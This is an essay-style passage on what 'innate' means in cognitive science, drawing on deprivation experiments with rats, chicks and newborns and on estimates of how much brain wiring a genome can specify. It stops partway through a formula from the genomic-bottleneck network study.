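The simplest definition of "innate", "present at birth", is both too broad and too narrow. It includes things babies learn in the womb, such as speech patterns that they respond to differently as newborns because they heard them there. It also leaves out many traits that people call innate but that appear long after birth, including much sexual and parental behaviour.

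"Not learned" is closer to what psychologists usually mean by "innate." The philosopher Ron Mallon quotes a remark by Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, that nobody has a better account of the word. But people acquire some things, such as scars, without learning them. Fodor himself imagined a pill that gives whoever swallows it a command of Latin, and nobody would call that knowledge innate.

Ritchie's *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?* defends the simple version anyway. Even empiricists agree that learning requires something unlearned, since babies learn about the world and rocks don't. On this view, empiricists and nativists disagree about how much of that starting equipment is built for particular subjects, such as language, and how much is general-purpose. "Innate" then just means "part of the starting equipment". The case of a pill that teaches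 Latin doesn't affect this dispute, because neither side proposes anything like it. This is a good answer, but it works only if the two sides agree on what sort of thing the starting equipment could include.

Calling knowledge innate also requires some idea of what learning is. Ritchie doesn't fully define learning, but holds that a process counts as learning only if the environment causes its inputs. By that test the self-wired circuit is unlearned, because the retina makes its own input. The duckling is harder to classify. A sibling's peep comes from the environment, while the duckling's own peep comes from its throat but still reaches its ear as sound. Some scientists also use "learning" for any selective process that prunes synapses, in which case the circuit might have learned too.

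Samuels (2002), in *Nativism in Cognitive Science*, defines innateness without choosing a theory of learning. On his account, a trait is innate if it is psychologically primitive and results from normal development. A trait is psychologically primitive if psychology cannot explain, even in principle, how anyone acquires it, though biology might. The condition about normal development rules out knowledge of Latin gained by taking a pill, as well as changes of character after a brain injury. The account is attractive partly because it makes clear what a nativist claim implies. If the object system is psychologically primitive, biologists rather than psychologists have to explain where it comes from.

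The difficulty is that the border between the two sciences is vague. Some songbirds have to hear their own species sing before they can sing its song. Others only need to hear some song, which triggers one they have never heard. Fodor thought triggering wasn't a psychological process, while many behavioural biologists think it is. Mameli and Bateson doubt that anything important depends on who is right. They also object that Samuels doesn't say what normal development is.

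### Waddington's valleys

The British biologist C. H. Waddington, who studied embryos, drew development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. The ball's path represents the history of a developing trait, and the valley where it ends up is the outcome. After a knock, the ball rolls back if its valley is deep, but it may go over the ridge into the next valley if its own is shallow. A second drawing shows the landscape from below, with points on its surface tied to genes, so that a mutation can change the shape of the valleys.

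Waddington called this tendency canalisation. As Mameli and Bateson quote him, it is the capacity of development "to produce a particular definite end-result" despite variation in where it starts and in what happens along the way. The philosopher André Ariew proposed that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalised against variation in the environment. One benefit of this account is that it allows degrees of innateness. A song that a bird develops even when raised in silence is more innate than one it develops only after hearing some song, which in turn is more innate than one that requires a tutor from the bird's own species.

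But every trait develops the same way despite some environmental differences and is changed by others. Human arms develop normally whether or not the mother watches television during pregnancy, but they may not if she takes thalidomide. Ariew could reply that only ordinary variation counts, but he would then need to define "ordinary" without relying on which traits already seemed innate to him.

Real birds' songs don't fall on a single scale of innateness either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery argued this by comparing the brown-headed cowbird with the song sparrow. A male cowbird's song depends little on the songs of other males, while a song sparrow's depends on them a great deal. But female cowbirds' responses influence the male's song more than courtship influences the songs of most sparrows. So which bird has the more innate song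 depends on which part of the environment a researcher looks at. In *Should we eliminate the innate?*, Khalidi (2009) replied that these objections to canalisation don't apply to his own account, which covers only mental abilities. He counts an ability as innate if the input that sets it off is much poorer than the ability itself. The duckling's preference would probably qualify, since hearing only peeps prepares it to recognise a hen.

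A second complaint is that the landscape describes reliable development but doesn't explain it. A ball rolls back because of gravity, but an embryo needs another mechanism, such as spare copies of genes or feedback that corrects errors.

Mameli and Bateson propose a stricter version, in which a trait is canalised only if evolution has produced a mechanism that protects its development against certain disturbances. This rules out the belief that water is a liquid, because children learn it from ordinary experience of water and, as far as anyone knows, no special mechanism ensures that they do. But the stricter version still fails as a definition of "innate". It excludes inherited diseases such as phenylketonuria, which no mechanism protects, and includes learned abilities if evolution has made the learning dependable.

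### Spelke's definition and the child who has heard about snakes

In her book *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke called a cognitive system innate if it is not learned, meaning that it is "present and functional on the infant's first effective perceptual encounters" with the things the system is about. An experiment she describes shows why the word "effective" matters. Cats that had grown up in the dark had to choose between walking onto a surface that looked near and one that looked like a drop. At first they walked onto both. They began to avoid the apparent drop a few days later, as their vision improved, even though all their experience had taught them that it was safe. Their earliest encounters with depth gave them no usable information, so those encounters don't count as effective under her definition.

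Schulz (2024), in *Core knowledge and its role in explaining uniquely human cognition*, gives a counterexample to Spelke's wording. Suppose a child has never seen a big snake but has learned from other people that big snakes are dangerous. When the child first meets one, the knowledge is present and ready to use, so it counts as innate under that wording even though the child learned it.

Schulz also described the opposite case. An infant might watch people act on false beliefs several times without learning anything from it. If the infant later came to understand false beliefs, that ability could still be innate, even though it was missing during those early encounters. Schulz therefore takes "not learned" to be the essential part of the definition.

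Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, agreed that the definition was inadequate and changed one word. A system is now innate if it is present and functional at the first effective *informational* encounter with the things it applies to. Hearing a parent talk about snakes, reading about them and seeing them on television are all informational encounters with snakes. The child in Schulz's example didn't know about the danger at the first such encounter, so that knowledge isn't innate. Spelke also corrected her definition of learning, so that a system counts as learned if informational encounters with the things it applies to have shaped it.

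The new wording works for the snake but less well for Schulz's other case, because someone has to decide which encounters were effective. If infants fail a test at one month and pass it at three, a nativist can say that the early encounters gave them no usable information, and an empiricist can say that the infants learned from them. Settling this takes an experiment that controls what the infant, or more often the animal, has encountered, rather than a better definition.

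The table shows how the definitions classify the three hard cases. Some of the verdicts are open to argument.

| Innate means | Duckling's preference for the hen's call | Circuit shaped by the brain's own firing | Belief that water is a liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at birth or hatching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not learned (Ritchie) | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Psychologically primitive (Samuels) | Probably not | Yes | No |
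| Resistant to ordinary variation (Ariew) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected by an evolved mechanism (Mameli and Bateson) | Probably | Probably | Not really |
| Present at the first effective informational encounter (Spelke) | Depends on whether a peep counts as an encounter with mallards | Yes | No |

The circuit is clearly innate by Spelke's definition, because retinal activity is not an encounter with any surface or object. This fits her suspicion that experience does shape the fetal brain, but that the most important experiences are ones the core systems themselves generate. So a system could be innate in her sense and still depend a good deal on neural activity before birth.

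### Is a concussion a kind of learning?

Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, think the whole approach is mistaken. Their premises are that learning involves functional changes that result from experience and that such changes begin in the embryo. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold moved a small piece of tissue from one newt embryo to another, and nearby cells that would otherwise have become skin formed a second nervous system. So what a cell becomes depends on its surroundings, even for the first nerve cells. Moore and Lewkowicz infer that learning arguably begins before an infant knows anything. If so, finding an ability at birth doesn't show that it is unlearned.

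They also argue more broadly that animals inherit genes and other resources rather than finished abilities, and that each individual builds its abilities anew. Calling an ability "core" because it is there at birth makes it easy to stop asking how it was built. They therefore think researchers should treat every kind of stimulation as potentially essential until an experiment rules it out. That includes hormones, sounds that reach the womb, and activity that one part of the brain sends to another. They see no good reason to put activity that starts inside the brain in a separate category.

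Spelke answers that her critics' notion of learning is too broad to guide research. A concussion from a fall can change how someone thinks, for example, but that change isn't learned. She also argues that their standard of proof is impossible to meet. A beating heart stimulates the body, and an experimenter can't remove it without killing the animal. Good experiments test a claim against reasonable alternatives. If researchers assume that abilities are learned until someone proves otherwise, she adds, they have no reason to run experiments on how infants learn, which hurts empiricists most.

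The concussion example seriously weakens the argument that the embryo's cells learn. Moore and Lewkowicz write that learning "entails" functional change through experience, which can mean two things. If all such change is learning, then concussions are learned. If they mean only that learning always involves such change, then the embryo's cells may change without learning anything, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The first reading also makes "learned" useless for sorting the hard cases, because the duckling, the circuit and the belief about water all count as learned.

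We can still conclude, more modestly, that an ability present at birth may depend on experience before birth. Gottlieb's experiments with ducklings show this without relying on a special definition of learning.

Spelke is right that nobody can rule out every alternative explanation, but which alternatives seem reasonable depends on what researchers have thought of. Few people would have guessed Gottlieb's finding that a duckling's own voice in the egg affects which mother it prefers. Griffiths and Machery give a similarly surprising example from rats, in which the mother's licking of male pups affects their sexual performance as adults. Daniel Lehrman made a related point in 1953, arguing that isolating an animal shows only that it can do without whatever the experimenter removed. Still, Gottlieb made his discovery in much the way Spelke recommends, by removing one experience and seeing what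 changed. Moore and Lewkowicz are more convincing about what remains to be explained than about what researchers must prove before calling knowledge innate.

Some philosophers, including Griffiths, would drop the word "innate" from science altogether. Dhein defends keeping the related distinction between instinct and learning. Bateson advised saying exactly what you mean, even if it takes a few more words. That advice seems sound for infant research, where "present at birth", "unlearned" and "typical of the species" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

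### Reliable, inherited and learned

Gottlieb later found that, besides tuning ducklings to the right call, the peeps protect them from learning the wrong one. When he played a chicken's maternal call to mallards, ducklings that had grown up mute and alone came to prefer it, but ducklings that had heard mallard peeps did not. Gottlieb called this experiential canalisation; in Waddington's terms, the experience deepens the valley.

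It may seem odd that learning could make an outcome more reliable, since people usually think of it as the source of differences between individuals. A very simple model shows how it can. Let w be some setting in the brain, such as the pitch an animal prefers, and let s be the value that its experience points to. Each experience moves the setting a fraction η of the way there:

w(new) = w + η × (s − w)

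After n experiences, the setting is

w(n) = s + (1 − η)ⁿ × (w(0) − s)

where w(0) is the setting the animal started with. If η is 0.1, then after 30 experiences (1 − η)ⁿ is about 0.04. Two animals that began with different settings but had the same experiences now differ by only 4 per cent of the original gap. Learning has removed most of the variation in the starting point, as the sides of a valley would.

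Learning doesn't remove variation in s, though, so the outcome is only as reliable as the lesson. Evolution can make a lesson reliable by having the animal produce it. A duckling makes its own peeps and a retina makes its own waves, and the parents' genes helped to build the body that produces them. The result can then be reliable, in that nearly every member of the species ends up with it. It is also inherited, because parents pass on what is needed to produce the lesson and respond to it. In the duckling's case, at least, there is a good argument that it is learned too. It need not be heritable in the statistical sense, because if every duckling has the preference, there is no variance to divide up. A trait can also move between these categories over many generations. In what Waddington called genetic assimilation, selection leads a trait that once needed a particular environment to appear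 without it.

An expectation about objects could be canalised in this way even if it depended on learning. It could also be like the belief about water, learned from experience with no help from evolution beyond a general ability to learn. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by watching normal infants in normal homes, because nearly all infants would end up with the same expectation in both cases. They might be able to do so by raising young animals in a place where things really did vanish when hidden, since a general learner should come to expect that.

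## Evidence from animals and newborns with little or no experience

Nobody can raise a human baby in the dark, or in a room where things really do vanish when hidden. Researchers can do both with other animals, and then reason from the animals to people. This is the deprivation argument:

1. An animal that has had no relevant experience still shows the ability.
2. Nothing else in the animal's experience could have taught it the ability.
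3. Humans share the mechanism behind the ability.
4. So the ability is innate in humans.

The first premise has the most evidence behind it.

### Depth without practice

In the 1950s the American psychologist Eleanor Gibson built the visual cliff to find out whether animals have to learn to see depth. An animal stands on a raised platform, with a patterned surface a small step down on one side and a similar surface far below on the other. A sheet of glass, lit so that it is invisible, lies just under the platform on both sides. Both sides are equally safe and feel the same underfoot, so the animal can detect the drop only by sight.

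Every land animal that Gibson tested avoided the deep side of the visual cliff. Rats raised in the dark avoided it the first time they came into the light, but cats raised in the dark did so only after a few days in the light. Newborn goats set off at once when she put them on the ground but stayed still on a small raised stand.

The rats' success is better evidence than the cats' early failure. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, point out that darkness keeps a rodent's visual cortex from maturing normally. An animal raised in the dark may fail because it lacks the ability or because its visual system is not working properly yet, but one that succeeds does so despite the handicap.

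Results from human infants are harder to interpret. Of the 27 crawling infants in Gibson's study who left the platform, only three crawled over the deep side. But all 27 were at least six months old, so they had already had plenty of time to learn about depth.

### Newly hatched chicks

Newborn rats and kittens are blind and helpless, so their mothers have to look after them, and researchers can't control everything they learn. Chicks can walk and peck soon after hatching, so a researcher can hatch them in darkness and decide what they see from their first moment in the light. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see (normally their mother) and trying to stay near it. A chick that has imprinted on a red ball will go and look for it, so researchers can find out where the chick expects the ball to be.

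Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara used imprinting to test whether chicks expect a hidden object to take up space. They raised each chick alone with a small object and let it practise rejoining the object after it went behind one of two identical screens. When they then offered two different screens, only one of which could have hidden the object (because it was wide enough, for example), the chicks went to that one. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did just as well. Versace and Vallortigara describe this as spontaneous reasoning without previous experience, which slightly overstates it, since the practice runs had shown the chicks an object disappearing and reappearing.

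Chicks have trouble with other hiding tasks. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, they are not very good at using the direction a ball was moving before it disappeared to work out where it will end up. They do better when the hidden thing is a social partner, or when they are chasing prey with a cage-mate present, so a lack of interest may explain some of their failures. Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, found that eight-day-old chicks reacted differently to the appearance of an unexpected object than to the absence of an expected one.

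Rugani, Rosa Salva and Regolin (2014), in *Lateralized mechanisms for encoding of object*, describe experiments on number in four-day-old chicks raised with a set of identical objects. The objects disappeared one at a time behind two screens, split five and ten or six and nine. The chicks tended to go to the larger group, which they could identify only by keeping a running total. In another experiment, four objects went behind one screen and one behind the other, and then some moved across in full view. The chicks went to the screen that now hid more.

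The earlier formula for how easily two numbers can be told apart gives 0.28/w for six against nine, which the chicks can tell apart, where w is the imprecision of the sense of number. It gives 0.45/w for four against eight, which should be easier but which human newborns fail to tell apart. If the formula applies to chicks, a four-day-old chick has a more precise sense of number than a newborn baby.

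The case for an early sense of room geometry depends most on animal studies. Versace and Vallortigara report that newly hatched chicks, without training, used the shape of an enclosure to look for an object they had imprinted on after it disappeared. Chicks raised in cages of different shapes were equally good at learning to use geometry. Cichlid fish raised in circular tanks could also find their way by the shape of a rectangular one, so they didn't need experience with corners to use geometry. But when the shape conflicted with a landmark, they relied on shape less than fish raised in rectangular tanks did.

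### One object for a week

Justin and Samantha Wood raise chicks in automated chambers that record everything the chicks do. The chambers contain no solid objects, only pictures on two facing screens. The food is grain, because a heap of grain doesn't behave like a single solid object. Staff wearing night-vision goggles feed the chicks in the dark.

*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) summarises Justin Wood's first experiment of this kind. For a week, each of 35 chicks saw one virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed this object and an unfamiliar one from 12 ranges of viewpoint. The chicks recognised their object from angles they had never seen.

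Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, made the task harder. Ten chicks saw only three still images of an object, 15 degrees apart, which changed once a second. Each chick then had 189 test trials, and the chicks spent more time with their own object on 59 per cent of them, a modest score compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The test was severe because the unfamiliar object always appeared at the angle from which the chick was used to seeing its own, so a chick that merely matched images would have gone to the wrong screen.

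The kind of visual experience chicks get also affects whether they learn to recognise objects. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, found that chicks raised with line drawings of objects, instead of objects with surfaces, did not learn to recognise the objects.

Automation also allows a check on older findings. An earlier study reported that newborn chicks learn which shapes tend to follow which in a sequence. Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019) repeated it with a preregistered plan and continuous tracking, and found no sign that chicks could do this. That result doesn't directly cast doubt on the chick studies of hidden objects, number and geometry, but most of those come from one group of Italian collaborators, and it is a good reason to repeat them with automated methods.

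*Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, by Justin and Samantha Wood, Ullman, Spelke and a fifth author, describes experiments on chicks raised in a virtual world. In the first experiment, no object ever hid another, yet the chicks still passed tests of object permanence. In the second, the chicks saw thousands of events in which objects jumped from one place to another while out of sight, and none in which hidden objects behaved normally. They still behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are.

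### "From what is the animal isolated?"

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman made a well-known criticism of the second premise when he attacked Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinct. Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, took behaviour that appears in an isolated animal to be innate. Lehrman replied that the important question is "From what is the animal isolated?"

Lehrman suggested that pecking, which looks instinctive because a chick that has never seen another bird does it soon after hatching, might grow out of movements the embryo makes in the egg. The embryologist Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos through windows in their eggshells. Early in incubation, the heartbeat rocks the embryo's head. Later the head bends when something touches it, then the beak opens as the head moves, and then the embryo swallows the fluid that gets in. If pecking does develop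 from this sequence, an isolated chick has had days of something like practice. Spelke is right that no experimenter can remove a heartbeat and keep the animal alive, but in Lehrman's example the heartbeat is one of the things that might contribute to pecking.

Isolation therefore can't show that the remaining experience contributed nothing, or that the withheld experience contributes nothing when animals grow up normally. What remained was often considerable:

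| Ability | What the experimenters withheld | What the animal still had |
|---|---|---|
| Rats avoid a drop | All light before the test | Touch, movement, and the eyes' own spontaneous firing |
| Chicks pick a screen large enough to hide an object | Other objects and, for some chicks, any contact with this one | Practice runs with two identical screens |
| Fish use the shape of a tank | Corners | Walls at various distances |
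| Chicks recognise an object from a new angle | All other objects | A week of watching one object |
| Chicks expect hidden objects to stay put | Any hidden object that did so | Turning away from things and finding them still there |

One way to narrow this down is to check whether the remaining experience carries any information about the ability. A nodding head gives a chick no information about whether things persist behind screens, so it can't have taught the chick that they do, though it might have helped its brain to grow. This test has limits, because a duckling's peeps prepare it to recognise the hen's call even though they sound little like it.

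The Woods explain their object recognition results by proposing that chicks learn extremely fast. Lee and colleagues call this "one-shot" visual learning, because a single object is enough. If they are right, a four-day-old chick that passes a test may have learned what it needed in four days. The term is a little misleading, though, because a week has about 600,000 seconds, and the chicks could walk around and look at their object for much of that time. They had a great deal of visual experience with little variety. That makes learning a more plausible explanation, since animals and machines can both learn a lot from repeated views of one thing as it turns.

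Fast learning explains well how chicks recognise objects from new angles, but it poorly explains why they expect hidden objects to stay put. The chicks had seen thousands of objects jump while hidden, and none stay put, so fast learners should have come to expect jumps. An empiricist could still say that the chicks learned about persistence from the walls of the room, which were always there when a chick looked back at them. But then the chicks would have had to extend that lesson to objects behind screens, against everything they had seen those objects do. An inborn expectation seems to me the likelier explanation, though the experiment is recent and other laboratories need to repeat it.

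### Chicks and babies

The third premise extends the argument from animals to people. Wood and Wood argue that birds and mammals process vision with homologous circuits, meaning circuits inherited from a common ancestor. Although the cells are arranged in clusters in birds and in layers in mammals, the circuits share cell shapes, patterns of connection and active genes. Part of the bird's forebrain also has cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex does in cats and monkeys. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* makes the same argument.

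Other neuroscientists think some of these similarities evolved separately, because the two lineages split more than 300 million years ago. Homologous structures can also work differently, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared anatomy or shared successes, because many different mechanisms can produce the right answer. For example, rats and toddlers both ignore a coloured wall when they are disoriented. Mice use a landmark to tell which of two rooms they are in, but ignore the same landmark when working out which way they are facing.

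Chicks and babies don't always match, so a chick's performance can be a poor guide to a baby's. *Asymmetric number–space association leads to more efficient processing of congruent information* describes an experiment in which chicks chose between groups of three and four objects with faces drawn on them. Fourteen chicks raised with seven different faces succeeded when tested with those faces, but fifteen raised with only seven copies of one face failed. Differences in appearance seem to have helped the chicks keep count, whereas ten-month-old infants don't use the difference between a duck and a ball to work out that there are two toys. Chicks recognise one another by their faces, so a separate system for faces may have helped them.

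In *Core knowledge as a neuro-ethologist views it* (2024), Vallortigara defends comparing chicks with people by discussing two cases in which they seemed to differ. In one, newly hatched chicks see a partly hidden object as a whole, but for years the evidence suggested that human infants couldn't do so until about four months. Then Eloisa Valenza and colleagues showed newborns a partly hidden rod that jumped rapidly between positions instead of sliding, and the newborns saw it as a single rod. Vallortigara thinks that newborns had the ability all along and that their immature motion perception had concealed it.

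The other case is the mental number line. Chicks associate small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right. Two critics suggested that the chicks were responding to the area, perimeter or density of the dots, but Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response* that they had run separate controls for such cues. A study of a traditional community without formal arithmetic found no such association, which suggested that reading and schooling cause it in humans. Vallortigara's group then tested Italian adults, Italian preschoolers and adults of the Himba, an African people with no writing system. Only the Italian adults showed the left-to-right pattern when the task was explicit, but all three groups showed it when the task was implicit.

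Both cases show that a result in chicks can be a good reason to test humans again, but not that humans develop the way chicks do. Versace and Vallortigara note that unlearned knowledge is especially useful to animals that must move and feed themselves soon after birth. Human babies have parents to carry and feed them, so natural selection may have left more for them to learn. Vallortigara finds this odd, because learning takes time and risks mistakes, and sees no reason why a species would lose machinery it already has. But although rats and cats both end up avoiding cliffs, only the rats did so at their first sight of one. The same ability, and perhaps the same mechanism, can depend on light to different degrees in different species.

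### Newborns, fetuses and two-month-olds

Human evidence could fill this gap, but researchers can't withhold experience from babies, so the closest they can get is to study newborns. Versace and Vallortigara think the strongest case is that newborns match syllables to pictures by number, because newborns have had little chance to learn that link. They accept that newborns might learn about faces or the layout of surfaces from a few hours of looking.

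Versace and Vallortigara cite a study of children whose situation was somewhat like that of dark-reared animals: they had been blind from early in life and gained their sight between the ages of 8 and 16. As soon as they could see, they experienced the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer illusions, in which surrounding lines make two equal lines look unequal. This is evidence against some psychologists' view that the illusions come from years of looking at roads, corners and buildings. However, the children had had years of touch and movement, and the illusions concern perceived length, which isn't core knowledge.

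In *The key to understanding core knowledge resides in the fetus*, Reid (2024) argues that even newborns have had too much experience to show what infants know before learning. Learning begins in the last three months of pregnancy, and the melody of a newborn's cry reflects what it heard in the womb. Reid thinks seeing may also begin then, since ultrasound has recorded fetuses moving their eyes in response to light on the mother's abdomen. A fetus also moves its own limbs and may notice when its mother responds, and either experience could prepare it to prefer things that move themselves.

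Spelke replies that dark-reared rats and chicks see at least as well as newborn humans, even though most of these studies kept the animals in the dark before birth or hatching as well as after. If rats and chicks can do without light in the womb or the egg, the faint glow that reaches a human fetus probably isn't essential either. This reply relies on the third premise. It also doesn't address Reid's suggestions about movement, because a rat in the dark still moves its limbs and feels its mother and littermates.

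O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 130 awake two-month-olds in Dublin using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned about half of them again at nine months. The infants watched three different pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts. The pictures grew larger on the screen to hold the infants' attention. At two months, 101 infants kept still enough to provide usable data.

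The researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of pictures. If the infant brain groups things by category, two different cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a towel. This was the case in the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the size, colour, elongation and compactness of the pictures. The overall pattern of similarities in two-month-olds had a correlation of 0.58 with that of adults, and the pattern in nine-month-olds had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. The division between animate and inanimate things was weaker, with a correlation of 0.20 at two months and 0.55 at nine months.

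These areas did not mature in order from simple features to complex ones. A region on the side of the brain that responds to whole objects in adults showed no reliable pattern at two months. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty said that the region might have some structure that differs from one infant to the next, which the study's comparison across infants would miss.

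The infants were 2.4 months old on average, counted from their due dates, so they had already had several hundred waking hours of visual experience. O'Doherty and colleagues therefore leave open whether infants learn the categories quickly in that time or whether the brain can distinguish categories from birth. They doubt that experience explains everything, because infants of that age see blurrily and have poor colour vision. They also found that an artificial network trained on photographs matched the infants' brain activity better than an untrained one did. This shows that a system can learn such features from images, but not that the infants did.

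Evolution can't have prepared infants specifically for shopping carts, so whatever separates a cart from a towel at two months must be a general sensitivity to shapes and textures, whether inborn or learned. The findings also concern what kind of thing an object is, which the core object system mostly doesn't represent. Even if the categories were present at birth, they would be evidence about vision, or perhaps about Spelke's system for forms, and not about whether infants understand that hidden objects persist.

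The same data could help answer the question, because 29 of the 130 infants were premature and so had been seeing for longer than full-term infants of the same age counted from the due date. The premature infants should have more developed categories if visual experience builds them, but the two groups should have similar categories if the brain develops them on its own schedule. O'Doherty and colleagues plan to compare the groups, although early birth can also affect the brain in other ways.

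### What the argument supports

Rats avoid drops even if they have never seen one before. If the Woods' latest result holds up, chicks expect hidden objects to reappear without ever having seen it happen, and they keep expecting this after thousands of contrary examples. The deprivation argument doesn't prove its conclusion, but it does show that, in at least some animals, such expectations don't have to come from watching the world behave that way.

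For humans, the strength of the case varies by system. It is strongest for objects, because newborn babies and chicks both see a moving, partly hidden thing as a whole. It is reasonable for number and for places, though the evidence for places comes only from animals. It is weakest for agents and social beings. Chicks are attracted to faces and to the movements of a walking animal even if they have never seen either, but this attraction doesn't show that they expect living things to have goals.

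None of these experiments shows how the abilities develop. A rat raised in the dark would avoid the cliff on its first day in the light if its genome specified its depth circuits connection by connection. It would also do so if the genome specified them only roughly and spontaneous activity in the retina trained them before the rat saw anything, because raising an animal in the dark doesn't stop its retinas from firing.

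## How much of a brain a genome can specify

A genome could specify an animal's depth circuits connection by connection only if it were large enough to list the connections. A worm's genome is large enough, but the human genome is too small by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### Counting the bits

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, and picking one of four takes two bits, so the genome can hold at most

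3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits

or about 0.8 gigabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared a figure of this size with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. A list would have to name the target of every one. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so the whole list takes

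10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 580,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome has roughly one bit for every 16,000 synapses.

Some of the assumptions make the gap look too small. The calculation gives every letter of DNA to the brain, although the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body. The list also records only which neurons connect, and not how strongly. (Zador thinks the strengths would add just a few bits each, since synapses are too noisy for very precise values.)

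Another assumption, that a neuron can connect to any other in the brain, makes the gap look too big. If each neuron's possible partners were limited to 10,000 neighbours, naming a target would take 13 bits, and the list of connections would still be about 200,000 times too long for the genome. *Lost in translation* uses a more conservative estimate of one bit per synapse, which still comes to some 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

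The worm *C. elegans* is the exception because its genome is large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A grid of which neurons connect to which takes 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. The wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

### Short rules and large brains

People don't inherit a list of their brain's connections, but they could still inherit a lot of knowledge, because a short rule can produce a very large structure. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" works as well for a billion cells as for a hundred. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. That would be true of wiring that no short rule can generate, but a genome needs very little information to specify a regular structure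 that is identical in every brain.

Zador's more interesting example of a short rule is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in one sentence and specifies a very complicated network. But carrying it out takes a huge amount of practice, so a rule with a short description can still require a lot of learning.

A genome of 6.4 billion bits can specify only a minute fraction of the wiring diagrams that 10¹¹ neurons allow, and those must have some regularity that a rule can capture. It is unclear whether the circuits behind core knowledge are regular enough. The content of core knowledge may not take up much space, since the code of a simple video-game physics engine fits in well under a megabyte, which is about a thousandth of the genome. But DNA would have to produce the same behaviour by growing cells, and nobody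 knows how many bits that would take.

The gap doesn't support rich innate knowledge either. Zador believes that most animal behaviour is innate, but his evidence comes from studies of animals. Closely related species of deer mice, for instance, dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. The arithmetic shows only that the genome must store such behaviour as rules for wiring. Zador thinks these rules often supply a scaffold that experience fills in. For example, when rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in their brains already form a map of it, but they need a new map for each new place.

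A rule can also rely on information that the genome doesn't contain. The genome doesn't specify each blood vessel, because vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen or nutrients. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, call this developmental compression. A cue that genes once specified now comes from another process in the body or from the environment, so the genome can be shorter. Genetic assimilation is the reverse, in which information moves from experience into the genome. The cue could even be activity that the nervous system generates, as long as the generator takes fewer genes to specify than the wiring it shapes.

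### Wiring by cell type

Real nervous systems save space by treating many neurons alike. Suppose a brain has 5,000 types of neuron, and its genome specifies how likely each type is to connect to each other type. That takes 25 million probabilities. At eight bits each, they take up 200 million bits, about 3 per cent of the human genome's capacity. The total is the same whether a type has a hundred cells or a hundred million.

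Genes can shrink such a table further by specifying a neuron's inputs and outputs separately. In *Modular transcriptional programs separately define axon and dendrite connectivity*, Kurmangaliyev, Yoo and colleagues (2019) studied eight subtypes of a class of visual neurons in the fruit fly. The subtypes combine two patterns of input with four patterns of output, and each pattern has its own programme of gene activity, so six programmes specify eight subtypes. The saving would grow with the number of patterns, since ten of each would give a hundred subtypes from twenty programmes.

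Researchers are starting to infer these rules from data. *Deciphering the genetic code of neuronal type connectivity through bilinear modeling* (Qiao, 2024) adapts the mathematics of recommendation systems, which match viewers with films, to predict from gene activity which types of neuron connect. *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* fits an adjustable wiring rule to a detailed model of part of the rat's cortex, with about 554,000 neurons and more than 5.5 billion synaptic sites, so that the simulated wiring matches measured statistics. But a great many circuits share the same statistics, and perhaps very few of them would do anything useful.

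### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compact wiring rules can produce a circuit with a specific skill. (Zador is one of the colleagues.) They used a large artificial network to stand for the brain and a much smaller one to stand for the genome. The small network generates every weight in the large one, as follows:

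1. Give each neuron in the large network a short binary label. For a neuron that receives one pixel of an image, the label encodes the pixel's row and column.
2. Feed the labels of two neurons into the small network. Its output is the weight of the connection between them.
3. Train the large network briefly on a task. (In the first round only, it starts with random weights.)
4. Train the small network to reproduce the weights that result.
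5. Replace all the large network's weights with the ones that the small network now generates, and go back to step 3.

For the task of recognising handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. In symbols, the small network is a function g that gives the weight between neurons i and j from their labels b:

w(i, j) = g(b(i), b(j))

The aim is to find a genome G that makes this quantity small:

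J = E₀(G) + γ × H(G)

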